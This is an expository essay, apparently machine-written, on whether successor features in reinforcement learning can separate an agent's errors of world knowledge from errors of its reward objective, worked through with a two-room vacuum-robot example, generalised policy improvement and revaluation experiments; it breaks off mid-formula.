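# Can successor features separate errors of world knowledge from errors of objective?

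## How a value splits into predicted states and reward weights

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts on its surroundings, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Most agents keep an estimate of how much reward lies ahead. Successor features split this estimate into a prediction of what the agent will encounter and a set of weights for how rewarding each of those things is. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the idea in a form suited to problems small enough to list every situation. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) extended it to larger problems.

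The split might help diagnose an agent's errors. When the agent's value estimate is wrong in conditions it never trained in, the fault might lie in the predicted states or the reward weights, which roughly correspond to what the agent has learned about the world and its objective. Whether the two parts keep these faults separate is open to dispute.

### States, policies and values

A robot vacuum cleaner works in two rooms, a hall and a kitchen. Its *state* is the room it is in. At every step it takes one of two *actions*, stay or cross, but a raised metal strip in the doorway stops half of its attempts to cross. The strip affects the *dynamics*, which are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. The *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks its actions. In the hall it always tries to cross, and in the kitchen it chooses either action with equal probability.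 Each step is scored by a number called the *reward*. A step in the kitchen earns 2 because the crumbs are there. A step in the hall earns −1 because there is less dirt to collect and the noise carries into the bedrooms.

Researchers call such a setup a Markov decision process if the next state depends only on the current state and action. Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor*, γ (gamma), multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.8 the kitchen's reward of 2 is worth 1.6 from one step away and 1.28 from two. The *value* of a state, V, is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state on for an agent that follows a given policy.

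### The successor representation

The successor representation finds the robot's value by first counting visits to each state, then applying the rewards. One could also find the value by simulating thousands of runs and averaging their total rewards.

Start with the chance of each move under the policy. From the hall the robot always tries to cross and gets through half the time, so it lands in the kitchen with probability 0.5. From the kitchen it tries on half its steps and gets through on half of those, which makes 0.25. These chances form the transition matrix P:

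| From | To hall | To kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The successor representation, or SR, is a second table of the same shape. Its entry M(s, s′) is the *occupancy* of s′ from s: the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, count the present moment as a visit, and the sums below do the same. A robot that starts in the hall therefore has one visit to the hall already. A step later it is in either room with probability 0.5, which after discounting adds 0.4 to each count. The step after that adds 0.24 for the hall and 0.4 for the kitchen. In matrix form the running total is

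M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …

where I, the identity matrix, stands for the present visit. This is a geometric series with shrinking terms, so it has a closed form:

M = (I − γP)⁻¹

For the robot, I − γP has the rows (0.6, −0.4) and (−0.2, 0.4), and inverting it gives:

| Start | Visits to hall | Visits to kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Kitchen | 1.25 | 3.75 |

Each row adds up to 5, which is 1/(1 − γ), because the robot has to be somewhere at every step.

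Values now follow in one line. Write the rewards of all states as a column r. The value is r now, plus γPr a step later, plus γ²P²r the step after, and so on. As *Reward Bases* lays out, taking r outside the brackets leaves exactly the series for M, so

V = Mr

The hall is worth 2.5 × (−1) + 2.5 × 2 = 2.5, and the kitchen 1.25 × (−1) + 3.75 × 2 = 6.25. (Conventions vary. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, start counting at the next state, which puts an extra P in front of the inverse. Their tables hold different numbers but work the same way.)

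### From states to features

A table works for two rooms but is impractical for a robot that steers by camera, because the robot almost never receives the same image twice and every image would need its own row and column. Successor features instead describe each state with a few numbers. The function that produces these numbers is the *feature map*, φ (phi), which can also describe a move from one state to another. In the vacuum cleaner example, the numbers are dirt collected and noise made, with φ(hall) = (1, 1) and φ(kitchen) = (2, 0). The reward is the sum of the features after each is multiplied by its weight. These *reward weights* are written w.

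r = φ · w

With w = (1, −2), the hall gets 1 − 2 = −1 and the kitchen gets 2, the same rewards as before.

The *successor features* of a state, ψ (psi), are the expected discounted sums of future feature values under the policy. A robot that starts in the hall expects 2.5 discounted visits to each room, which give 2.5 × 1 + 2.5 × 2 = 7.5 units of dirt and 2.5 units of noise, so ψ(hall) = (7.5, 2.5). The same sum for the kitchen gives (8.75, 1.25). Multiplying by the weights gives the correct values for the two rooms, 2.5 and 6.25. If the feature map only identifies the room, with (1, 0) for the hall and (0, 1) for the kitchen, then ψ is a row of M and w is the list of rewards.

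An agent that chooses actions needs a value for each action too. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and successor features give it in the same way:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

In the kitchen, staying has successor features (9, 1) and trying to cross has (8.5, 1.5), so the two action values are 7 and 5.5. The robot would collect more reward if it stopped tossing its coin and stayed.

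This split is useful when the reward changes. Suppose the family leaves for the day and noise no longer matters. Setting w to (1, 0) gives new values for the old policy, 7.5 and 8.75, without any new experience. Carvalho and colleagues give a kitchen example, where an agent has already learned to open a fridge and to open a drawer. Its successor features for opening the fridge predict apples and milk, and those for opening the drawer predict forks and knives. When the task is to get milk, the agent multiplies both predictions by the new weights and opens the fridge.

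Barreto and colleagues compare w to the tastes of an animal that is sometimes hungry and sometimes thirsty, or to the shifting prices of goods from a stable production line. They also allow a weight to be read as reflecting both how desirable a feature is and how available it is. That reading makes it harder to treat w as purely the objective, because availability is a fact about the world.

### How an agent learns the two parts

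The robot starts out with neither P nor M and has to learn from its own steps. The standard method for values is temporal-difference learning. After each step the agent takes the reward received plus γ times its estimate for the state it has reached, and moves its estimate for the state it left a small way towards that target. The method rests on the Bellman equation,

V(s) = r(s) + γ E[V(s′)]

where E averages over the possible next states. Successor features obey the same recursion, with features where the reward stood:

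ψ(s) = φ(s) + γ E[ψ(s′)]

So the robot can learn them by the same method. Suppose it is in the hall and its estimates are already right. If the strip stops it, the target is (1, 1) + 0.8 × (7.5, 2.5) = (7, 3). If it gets through, the target is (1, 1) + 0.8 × (8.75, 1.25) = (8, 2). The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average target is (7.5, 2.5). This equals the current estimate, so the updates cancel on average. Dayan demonstrated this kind of learning for the SR on a navigation task.

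The weights can be found by ordinary regression, without recursion, because they only have to reproduce the rewards of single steps. The regression finds the w that brings φ · w closest to the rewards received, usually by least squares. For the robot, two accurate observations are enough. The kitchen's reward fixes the weight on dirt at 1, and the hall's reward then fixes the weight on noise at −2.

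Errors arise when the features leave out something that the reward depends on. With dirt as its only feature and equal numbers of samples from both rooms, the robot's best weight is 0.6, which predicts rewards of 0.6 and 1.2 when the real ones are −1 and 2. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, list this misfit as a source of error separate from any error in ψ. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), least squares in practice cannot reconstruct rewards exactly.

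### What three kinds of learner store

Successor features fall between two older designs. A *model-free* learner stores fully computed values, while a *model-based* learner stores the rewards and a one-step model of the dynamics, and computes values when it needs them. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, by Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, describes the successor representation (SR) as storing partly computed values.

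| Learner | Contents of memory for the vacuum cleaner | Work at decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Finished values: 2.5 and 6.25, or one per action | Look up the answer |
| Successor representation | Four occupancies and two rewards | One weighted sum per value |
| Model-based | Chance of each move for each action, and two rewards | Chain many one-step predictions together |

The SR needs extra memory to be fast at decision time. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) note in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that it needs an entry for every pair of states. With 100 rooms, that means 10,000 entries, while a model-free learner needs 100 state values.

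The designs also respond differently to change, a difference psychologists used in maze experiments with rats long before anyone wrote down an SR. When the family leaves for the day, the model-free robot cannot correct for noise directly, because its values of 2.5 and 6.25 contain no separate entry for it. The robot has to drive around until the new rewards have worked their way into both numbers. If someone instead removes the metal strip, so that every attempt to cross succeeds, a model-based learner only has to correct its chance of crossing. In the SR, all four occupancies are out of date. The hall's row should now be about 2.14 and 2.86, and the kitchen's about 1.43 and 3.57. Carvalho and colleagues trace this to the way the SR discards individual transitions and keeps only their long-run totals.

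Researchers disagree about whether to call the SR a model. Carvalho and colleagues reserve the term "predictive model" for something an agent can run forward step by step, and put the SR in a separate class. Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, classifies both the SR and successor features as "multi-step model-based" methods. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* describes the SR as a world model. The label matters only because it suggests an answer to the disputed question of how much of ψ is knowledge of the world. Here, *world knowledge* means only what the agent has learned about the dynamics, apart from its policy and its rewards. *Objective* means the reward function or reward weights that the agent has learned, compared with the ones its designers intended.

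### When a value is wrong

A *value error* is the learned value minus the true value, for the same state and the same stated policy and reward. The policy has to match because otherwise the difference may only reflect two different policies, such as two routes for driving around the house.

Suppose a robot's learned value for the hall is 5 and the true value is 2.5, so the value error is +2.5. One robot could have perfect predictions but a weight of −1 on noise, which gives 7.5 − 2.5 = 5. Another could have the right weight, −2, but predict only 1.25 units of noise where 2.5 is correct, which also gives 7.5 − 2.5 = 5. The robots can't be told apart by their value alone, but it looks easy to do so by inspecting the predictions ψ and the weights w.

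In that comparison, the true reward is the one the designers intended, which may differ from the signal the robot received in training. For example, the first robot's noise score may have come from a microphone that picks up half the sound. Regression would then return a weight of −1 and fit the training data perfectly. The weight would still be wrong, because the family cared about all the noise in the house, including the half the microphone missed.

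Such errors matter most *off-distribution*, in conditions that training did not cover, and these come in several forms.

- **New states.** Someone carries the robot into a bedroom it has never entered. Training data can also lack actions within familiar states, and Jeen shows that agents with small or uniform datasets overestimate the value of what the data leave out.
- **New rewards.** The family leaves and noise stops mattering, while the rooms and the strip stay as they were. A whole research area, zero-shot reinforcement learning, studies agents that train without the final task's reward and must then act on it with no further learning or planning.
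- **New dynamics.** Someone takes up the strip. Jeen tested a version of this by training agents on simulated bodies with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, then running them at 1.0 and 2.0 times.

The question is whether someone who can read an agent's ψ and w can tell if an off-distribution value error comes from the agent's world knowledge or its objective.

Barreto and colleagues describe the dynamics as decoupled from the rewards, so that "only the relevant module must be relearned" when one of them changes. On a hopeful view, an error should be just as easy to locate. A more guarded view accepts that the weights w describe only rewards but adds, citing *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), that the successor features ψ depend on the current policy as well as the dynamics, so an error in ψ need not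 be an error in knowledge of the world. A sceptical view is that values do not determine the split at all. Di Ventura and colleagues observe that for any single reward, one can use the reward itself as the only feature and set w = 1, so that everything the agent has learned about its objective is in φ and ψ.

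## The case that the two parts can be blamed separately

The case for blaming the two parts separately rests on how an agent learns them. The vacuum cleaner needs no reward to learn which rooms it will visit, and it can learn the reward for a step in the kitchen without predicting anything beyond that step. If the two parts are learned from different data, a tester should be able to check each against its own data. The researchers who developed these methods mostly wanted agents that adapt quickly to a new reward, so the argument for diagnosis relies on work done for another purpose.

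### A map learned without rewards

Dayan introduced the successor representation to help an agent apply what it learns in one state to other states like it. Two states count as alike if similar states tend to follow them.

Distance on a map can be a poor guide to how soon an agent will reach a place. In a small 1990 experiment, described in *Navigating through Temporal Difference*, Dayan put an agent on a grid with a barrier and had it look for a goal in an unknown place. The squares (1,6) and (2,6) touch, but the barrier runs between them, so the agent needs many steps to get from one to the other. Dayan gave the agent extra units that predict its discounted visits to each square, an early form of the successor representation. From (2,6), the prediction for (1,6) is low.

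The agent can learn all this while wandering at random with no goal. Psychologists call this latent learning, and have seen it in rats, which learn almost as much about a maze without food as with it. Dayan compared agents with and without the extra units, and with and without 6,000 steps of unrewarded wandering beforehand, and found a significant improvement in how fast they learned the way to the goal. Dayan writes that what the units learn about the barrier is "entirely independent of whether or not the agent is reinforced". If a map learned without reward has the barrier in the wrong place, the reward can't have caused the error.

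However, the map is independent of reward only until the reward changes how the agent moves. In the same paper, after 2,000 rewarded iterations the agent walked almost the best path to the goal, and its predictions for squares off that path headed towards zero. Dayan called this a severe limitation, since most of what the agent had known about the layout was lost with them.

The 1993 paper again used a navigation task, this time to illustrate the resulting code, in which each place corresponds to a pattern over many units and places with similar futures have similar patterns. This is evidence about generalisation between states and has no direct bearing on finding faults.

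Dayan's original formula also does not fully separate the world from the reward. According to *dayan1993*, a reader's notes on the paper, the weight on a state next to the goal is the probability of stepping from there into the goal, multiplied by the reward at the goal. If that step became less likely, the weight would fall even if the reward stayed the same. The successor features of Barreto and colleagues can avoid this because their feature map can describe a move from one state to the next. Arriving at the goal can then be a feature, so the chance of arriving goes into ψ and w holds only the size of the reward.

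### Two parts, two tests

Barreto and colleagues described relearning only the relevant module as a "potential benefit" of successor features, and then focused on changes of reward. Later papers state the separation with less hedging. Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*, call successor features "reward-independent".

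It is a short step from relearning to diagnosis. Anyone who can retrain one part alone must have data for that part and a measure of how badly it fits, and the same measure can serve as a test. For the weights, that measure is the error of the regression on single-step rewards. For the successor features, Barreto and colleagues minimise the average of

(φ + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a))²

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action the policy picks there. The reward r does not appear.

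The two robots valued the hall at 5 instead of 2.5, one because of its weight on noise and the other because of its noise prediction.

| Robot | Predicted reward for a step in the hall (true: −1) | Predicted noise from the hall onwards (true: 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | 0 | 2.5 |
| Wrong prediction | −1 | 1.25 |

A tester who watches single steps will find the first robot's error but miss the second's. To find the second error, the tester can let that robot drive around and add up the discounted noise, which averages 2.5. The Bellman equation is a quicker check. If the robot predicts 1.25 units of noise from either room, the equation gives 1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2 for the hall, which contradicts the prediction of 1.25.

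Both tests need data from the conditions where the value was wrong, and the first also needs correct rewards. If a tester scores noise with the same faulty microphone used to train the first robot, the test will miss the error in the robot's weight, so someone in the family would have to rate a few steps by ear.

Researchers have proposed or run versions of each test, though for other reasons. Barreto and colleagues suggest that an agent could monitor the error of φ · w to notice when its task has changed. Their own agents didn't need to, because they received a signal at every change. In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) tracked the error in ψ while an agent learned new tasks. They had added a second training objective to the learning of ψ and wanted to check that it still produced valid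 successor features. The average error across 10 runs on all their test tasks fell during training, which satisfied them that the features were valid.

The argument is strongest when the agent learns ψ before anyone has chosen a task. Grimm and colleagues train in this order. The agent first finds features of its surroundings by itself, such as an object's position or colour, and divides the range of each into bins. It then learns one policy for bringing each feature into each bin, along with the successor features of every policy. When it later meets a task with rewards, it only has to fit w by linear regression. With k features and m bins, the km policies can reach at least (m + 1)^k different goals, so two features with three bins each give at least 16 goals from six policies. This guarantee excludes tasks like cooking, where the order of the steps matters. An error in ψ can't have come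 from the final task's reward, although each policy still pursues a goal that the agent set for itself.

*Accelerating Learning in Constructive Predictive Frameworks with the Successor Representation* (2018) describes a grid world modelled on Dayan's, in which the agent had to predict a new signal every 50 episodes. An agent that already has a good successor representation, ψ, only needs to learn weights that predict each new signal one step ahead, and can multiply them by ψ to get the long-run prediction. An error in ψ would therefore tend to spoil the predictions of many signals, while an error in one signal's weights would spoil only that signal's predictions. A tester could also look for this pattern by trying the same agent on several rewards.

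### How an agent reuses old policies

Multiplying ψ by new weights gives the value of an old policy under a new reward. The agent still needs a good policy for the new reward, and Barreto and colleagues get one by combining old policies, which they call *generalised policy improvement*. *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) explains the method with the example of a commuter who knows three routes to the office, past two cafés.

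1. The agent stores the successor features of each policy. Here the policies are the routes, and the features are distance, coffee and food. The blue route has a length of 4, coffee rated 3 and food rated 5.
2. The agent receives or learns the weights for today's task. On a hungry day they are −1.5 for distance, 1 for coffee and 1 for food, so the blue route is worth −6 + 3 + 5 = 2. After breakfast the weight on food drops to 0 and the same route is worth −3.
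3. For every action open to it, the agent works out what it would get by taking that action and then following each stored policy. It picks the action with the highest figure.
4. In the next state it does the whole comparison again, with every stored policy back in the running.

On the hungry day, the blue route has the highest value from home, so the commuter follows it to café A. From there, the stored orange route has a higher value, and it goes past café B. The commuter therefore visits both cafés on a path that none of the three routes follows from start to finish, and this path is the best one for those weights. Without the orange route, the commuter would not have gone from A to B.

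The method comes with a guarantee. If every stored value estimate is within ε (epsilon) of the truth, the combined policy is worth at most 2ε/(1 − γ) less than the best stored policy, from any state. With exact estimates it is at least as good as all of them. A second theorem compares the combined policy π with the best possible policy for a new task i:

Q_i*(s, a) − Q_i^π(s, a) ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) (φ_max min_j ‖w_i − w_j‖ + ε)

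The left side is what the agent loses by using π. On the right, w_i holds the weights of the new task and w_j those of a task the agent has already solved. The min_j selects the solved task whose weights are closest to those of the new task. φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector, and ε is the largest error in any of the value estimates.

The proof starts from two tasks whose rewards differ by at most δ on any step. Over an infinite run, the discounted differences add up to at most δ/(1 − γ). An agent that applies the old task's best policy to the new task can lose at most twice that amount. Half of this bound covers the difference between the best achievable values of the two tasks, and the other half covers the change in the old policy's value under the new reward. Since rewards are φ · w, δ is at most φ_max times the distance between the weights. The earlier guarantee then adds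 the term with ε.

For the vacuum cleaner, γ is 0.8, so the factor in front is 10. The longest feature vector is the kitchen's (2, 0), with length 2. Suppose the robot has solved the task with weights (1, −2) and the family now minds noise slightly less, with a weight of −1.9. The loss is then at most 2 + 10ε. If the new weight is instead −1, the bound rises to 20 + 10ε, which is uninformative because every value under those weights lies between 0 and 10, so the loss cannot exceed 10 anyway.

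One of the two terms, the distance between w_i and w_j, compares the true weights of two tasks, so it can be large even for an agent that has learned both perfectly. The other term, ε, covers every mistake the agent makes, and Barreto and colleagues say explicitly that it accounts for errors in both the learned ψ and the learned w. The two terms therefore don't separate errors of objective from errors of world knowledge. For example, the two robots with a hall value of 5 are both off by 2.5 on the action of crossing, so ε is at least 2.5 for each, and the theorem does not distinguish between them. Later work on zero-shot agents gives bounds with three separate error terms.

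### Trials with changing rewards

Barreto and colleagues' main experiment takes place in four connected rooms containing 12 objects of three classes. The agent picks up an object by passing over it and receives the reward for that object's class, which is between −1 and 1. Reaching the goal in the farthest room always earns 1 and ends the episode. The researchers drew new rewards for the three classes every 20,000 transitions, for a total of 250 tasks and five million transitions. The walls, the layout of the objects and the effects of the actions never changed.

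The researchers compared their successor-feature agent with ordinary Q-learning, which learned every task from scratch, and with a version of Q-learning that sometimes followed old policies. The version that reused policies collected about twice the average return of ordinary Q-learning. The successor-feature agent collected more than twice as much as the policy-reusing version, whether the researchers gave it perfect features or had it learn features from the first 20 tasks.

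The split itself helped early on, but most of the lasting advantage came from the library of old policies. The researchers reran the experiment with generalised policy improvement switched off, so that the agent had separate ψ and w but could not choose among old policies. This agent beat the policy-reusing learner at first, and later the two performed about equally well.

Another trial came closer to testing diagnosis, because the researchers damaged a known part of the agent, its feature map. They added 15 worthless objects of six new classes, which raised the number of features from 4 to 10, and they added random noise to every feature. Each change lowered the agent's return, and the two effects roughly added up. A real test of diagnosis would start with a damaged agent and try to identify the faulty part. This trial also could not have distinguished errors in ψ from errors in w, because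 both depend on the feature map.

The second experiment used a simulated robot arm with two joints and 12 target positions. The agent trained on four targets for 200,000 transitions each, and the researchers tested it on all 12. It came close to the best possible performance on each training target soon after it began training on that target, and its scores on the other targets rose at the same time, including the eight it never trained on. The design made this easier in two ways. The agent's features were based on its distances to all 12 targets, so it was learning to predict its distances to those eight throughout training. The researchers also supplied the correct weights, w, as a list of zeros with a single 1 for the current target. Any value errors must therefore have been in ψ, but the researchers reported returns and did not measure those errors.

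Both experiments kept the dynamics fixed and measured the reward the agent collected. They are good evidence that an agent can keep its successor features ψ and adapt quickly to a new reward. They did not test the claim that an agent can also keep its reward weights w and relearn only ψ when the dynamics change, and both claims must hold to diagnose which part is at fault.

### Rewards that the features cannot express

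The 2016 theorem assumes that the features can reproduce the new reward exactly. In the 2018 paper, Barreto and colleagues dropped this assumption. If r is the real reward and r_i is a reward that the features can express, ideally the closest one, the loss is at most

(2/(1 − γ)) (‖r − r_i‖ + min_j ‖r_i − r_j‖ + ε)

where each pair of bars stands for the largest difference on any single step. The first term is new. It measures how far the real reward lies beyond the reach of the features, so one kind of reward error now has a place of its own. An agent whose features are adequate but whose regression went wrong still has its error in ε.

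The experiment took place in a three-dimensional room containing televisions, balls, hats and balloons, which the agent saw only as 84-by-84-pixel images from its own position. Each task assigned a reward to each of the four object types. The agent used its own estimates of the training tasks' rewards as features, so each entry of ψ was an ordinary action value. On new tasks it only had to fit w, and it performed well almost at once. It did well even when touching certain objects gave a negative reward, although every reward in training had been positive. Agents that had to learn the new tasks by reinforcement learning eventually matched it on some of them and sometimes surpassed it.

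The researchers then trained an agent on tasks that always gave the third and fourth types of object the same reward, so no choice of w could express a preference between them. When the test tasks called for such a preference, performance sometimes suffered, but generally not by much. This robustness is useful in an agent, but it makes diagnosis harder, because an agent can misrepresent its objective and still collect nearly as much reward. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that w is right.

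The reverse can happen too. Barreto and colleagues point out that if all the training rewards were negative, the features could still express every task, but standing still would be the best policy in each training task. An agent that had stored only that policy should not be expected to do well once objects become worth collecting. Its ψ could be exact for standing still and its w exact for the new reward. Neither test would then show an error, and the stored policies would have no value error either. Any poor performance would come from the limited range of policies the agent had learned in training.

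In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, Alver and Precup (2021) point out that the promise of doing no worse than the old policies "does not say much" if the old policies are weak. To fix this, they train one policy per feature, which collects that feature and leaves the others alone. They prove that, under certain assumptions, combining these policies yields the highest possible total reward on every task the weights can express. One assumption is that actions have no random effects, so the result would not apply to the vacuum cleaner and its metal strip.

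### Changing a distant reward

An earlier experiment came closer to isolating one part. In *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues (2016) built a neural network that learned features from raw images and had separate branches for predicting rewards and successor features (ψ). Training alternated between adjusting the features and weights to predict rewards and reconstruct the images, and holding these fixed while the network learned ψ. This kept the two training signals separate, so errors in ψ never altered the features.

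The agent learned to cross a maze in which each step cost 0.5, stepping on water cost 1 and reaching the goal earned 1. After training, the researchers raised the reward at the goal to 3 and left the goal where it was. The agent's value for the best first move, in the starting corner far from the goal, was now too low. They updated only w, and the value quickly converged to its new level.

This is a promising model for diagnosis, since one can repair one part, leave the other alone and see whether the error goes away. But Kulkarni and colleagues already knew which part was out of date, because they had changed the reward themselves, and they did not try the matching experiment of moving a wall and repairing only ψ. Their change was also mild. A bigger reward in the same place gave the agent little reason to take another route, so its old predictions still fitted its behaviour. If the reward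 had moved to another corner, ψ would still have held predictions for walks to the old one.

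## The case that predicted occupancy mixes the world with the policy

Those predictions for walks to the old corner would still be accurate for an agent that kept walking there. Because ψ depends on the policy as well as the dynamics, an agent that knows the dynamics perfectly can still have errors in ψ. This is an objection to attributing errors to the two parts separately.

Several researchers have described the drawbacks of this dependence. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, compare learning ψ to learning the values of a single policy. Two papers co-authored by Samuel Gershman, one by Russek and colleagues and one by Carvalho and colleagues, also make the point. Carvalho and colleagues list policy dependence first among the successor representation's limitations. They illustrate it with a maze in which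 one square lies some way off, on the shortest path to the goal. In the same maze, the expected number of discounted visits to that square is 0.16 for an agent that moves at random and 0.66 for an agent with the best policy.

### Three changes to a small maze

An agent stands at a start point between two doors. The left door leads to room A, where the agent can pick X, with a reward of 0, or Y, with a reward of 3. The right door leads to room B, whose only exit leads to Z, with a reward of 5. Each run ends at X, Y or Z after two moves, so discounting is unnecessary. The agent has learned to pick Y whenever it is in A, and it goes right at the start point.

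Let the features record which of X, Y and Z the agent reaches. The weights w are then the three rewards, (0, 3, 5), and ψ holds the expected visits to each place:

| Choice | X | Y | Z | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left from the start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Right from the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| X in room A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y in room A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Exit from room B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

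Each test makes one change to the original set-up, which is restored before the next test. The agent is shown the change from close by, so that it never walks there from the start. Psychologists call such tests revaluations.

*Reward revaluation* changes only a distant reward. Suppose the reward at Z falls to 1 and the agent learns this by starting a run at Z. Its weight for Z drops to 1, so going right is now worth 1, and on its next run from the start it correctly goes left.

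*Transition revaluation* changes which state follows which. Suppose the exit from B now leads to X. The agent starts a run in B, ends up at X, and corrects its row for B. Its row for the right door does not change, because the agent has not gone through that door since the exit changed. The agent still values the right door at 5, although it is now worth 0.

*Policy revaluation* changes a reward so that a different action becomes best at a later state. Suppose the reward at X rises to 10 and the agent learns this by starting in A. It now prefers X whenever it is in A, but its row for the left door still ends at Y. It therefore values left at 3 and goes right for a reward of 5 instead of left for 10, even though every transition and reward it knows is correct.

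In both failures the weights are right and the error appears in ψ. When B leads to X, the row for right should be (1, 0, 0) but is (0, 0, 1). When X rises to 10, the row for left should be (1, 0, 0) if the agent is to act well, but is (0, 1, 0). Each row has a visit somewhere else in place of a visit to X. A tester who looks only at the size of the error in ψ can't tell whether the agent has outdated knowledge of where a door leads or an outdated policy.

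### Which learners pass

Russek and colleagues ran all three kinds of test on simulated agents in grid mazes. They scored each test as pass or fail, and reported that no choice of parameters lets a failing design pass.

| Learner | Reward revaluation | Transition revaluation | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| SR learned from each step | Passes | Fails | Fails |
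| SR rebuilt from a one-step model | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| SR with enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Fully model-based | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The agent that learned its SR from each step passed reward revaluation, but it had first explored the maze at random, which made the test easier. A random walker's predictions cover the whole maze, so a new reward anywhere raises the values around it. Random exploration would also help in the two rooms. If the agent had picked X and Y equally often, its row for left would be (0.5, 0.5, 0). When X rose to 10, left would be worth 6.5. The agent would correctly go left, even though 6.5 is too low for an agent that always picks X.

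The most telling failure is that of the agent that rebuilds its SR. It stores the chance of each move for each action, together with a record of its own habits, and combines the two before every decision. Russek and colleagues chose this design because they suspect that the brain predicts states in one area and applies rewards in another, further downstream. When they put a barrier in its way, the agent took the detour at once. They then trained it to walk to one reward from two starting points and placed it directly on a new, larger reward elsewhere. From the first starting point, it still headed for the old one. Its dynamics and its rewards were both correct and stored separately, and its values were still wrong, because it had combined the dynamics with outdated habits. (In the two rooms, the way it learned of the change would matter. If it started in A and picked X often enough, its record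 of its habits would catch up.)

The agent with replay avoids this by revisiting remembered steps between decisions. For each remembered step, it updates its predictions as if it would next take the best action under its current weights, whatever it did at the time. It passed policy revaluation with 10,000 replayed steps, but with too few it passed only reward revaluation. People have trouble with the same two tests, according to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*.

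### How old rewards get into ψ

Suppose a second agent trains in the same two rooms when the reward at X is 4. It learns to pick X in A, so its row for left is (1, 0, 0). The rewards at X, Y and Z then become 10, 3 and 5, and both agents learn them. The two agents now have the same weights and the same information about the doors, but the first values going left at 3 and the second values it at 10. The difference comes entirely from earlier rewards that neither agent still stores.

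The old rewards survive in the policy. The chance of moving from state s to s′, which goes into the successor representation, is

P^π(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent picks action a, and P(s′ | s, a) belongs to the dynamics. Old rewards shaped π, and π is part of every later prediction. Updating w does nothing to remove it. The training error for ψ contains no reward, but it does contain the next action, a′, which the agent picks with the help of its weights.

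*Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, by Lehnert, Littman and Stefanie Tellex, gives a similar example with two tasks that share all their transitions. A different reward changes the best action at a later state, which changes the successor features of an earlier state.

The same paper shows the effect during learning. An agent crossed a 10-by-10 grid to a goal that moved to another corner every 100 episodes, while the grid stayed the same. Keeping ψ helped the agent, which averaged 34.5 steps per episode, compared with 99.5 for a model-free learner. But the error in ψ swung between very low and high values, even though the agent quickly found a nearly optimal path each time. The researchers attribute the swings to the changing policy. Exploration also restarted whenever the goal moved, so some of the error may have come from squares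 the agent had rarely visited. In either case, a tester who used this error to measure world knowledge would have concluded that the agent repeatedly lost its knowledge of the grid.

When the researchers instead kept exploration at a constant 30 percent, the agent learned to reach the first goal but hit the 200-step limit after the goal moved. When a reward like the first one returned, the agent solved the task easily because its ψ had been right for the first goal throughout.

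An outdated ψ is still a useful starting point for learning. Lehnert (2021), in *Encoding Reusable Knowledge in State Representations*, found that carrying ψ over to a new goal sped up learning significantly. But when the goal moved only to a diagonally adjacent square, a model-free agent that carried over the values it had already learned performed best.

Lehnert and Littman also compare a model-free learner with a successor-feature learner when both use linear functions of the same features, start with equal values and train on the same steps. They prove that if the features express the reward exactly, the two learners have identical values after every update. In the proof, multiplying each update of ψ by w gives the model-free update. So while the reward stays the same, splitting the value into ψ and w does not change its errors.

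### Storing more policies

One repair is to store a library of policies, like the commuter's routes. If the agent had also stored a policy that picks X in room A, it would have a second row for left, (1, 0, 0). When X rose to 10, generalised policy improvement would compare values of 3 and 10 for left with 5 for right, and the agent would go left. The library also helps a tester, because each prediction is for a known policy and a change in the agent's habits can't make it wrong. But the agent must have stored a suitable policy in advance. With ten rooms and two choices in each, there are 1,024 policies that make one fixed choice per room, although the agent can combine some of them as it goes.

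Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, replace the list with the set of predictions for every possible policy. For the left door, this set contains (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and all mixtures of the two. Given new rewards, the agent picks the point with the highest value. The set depends only on the doors and the features, so an error in it would be an error about the world. However, the method must start with an accurate model of the world, so it is little use to a tester who wants to find out whether an agent's model is accurate. Brantley and colleagues also say that their implementation does not scale to large, unknown environments.

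*Proto successor measures* pursue the same aim with learned predictions. As Di Ventura and colleagues describe the method, it writes predicted visits as

m = Φ · y + b

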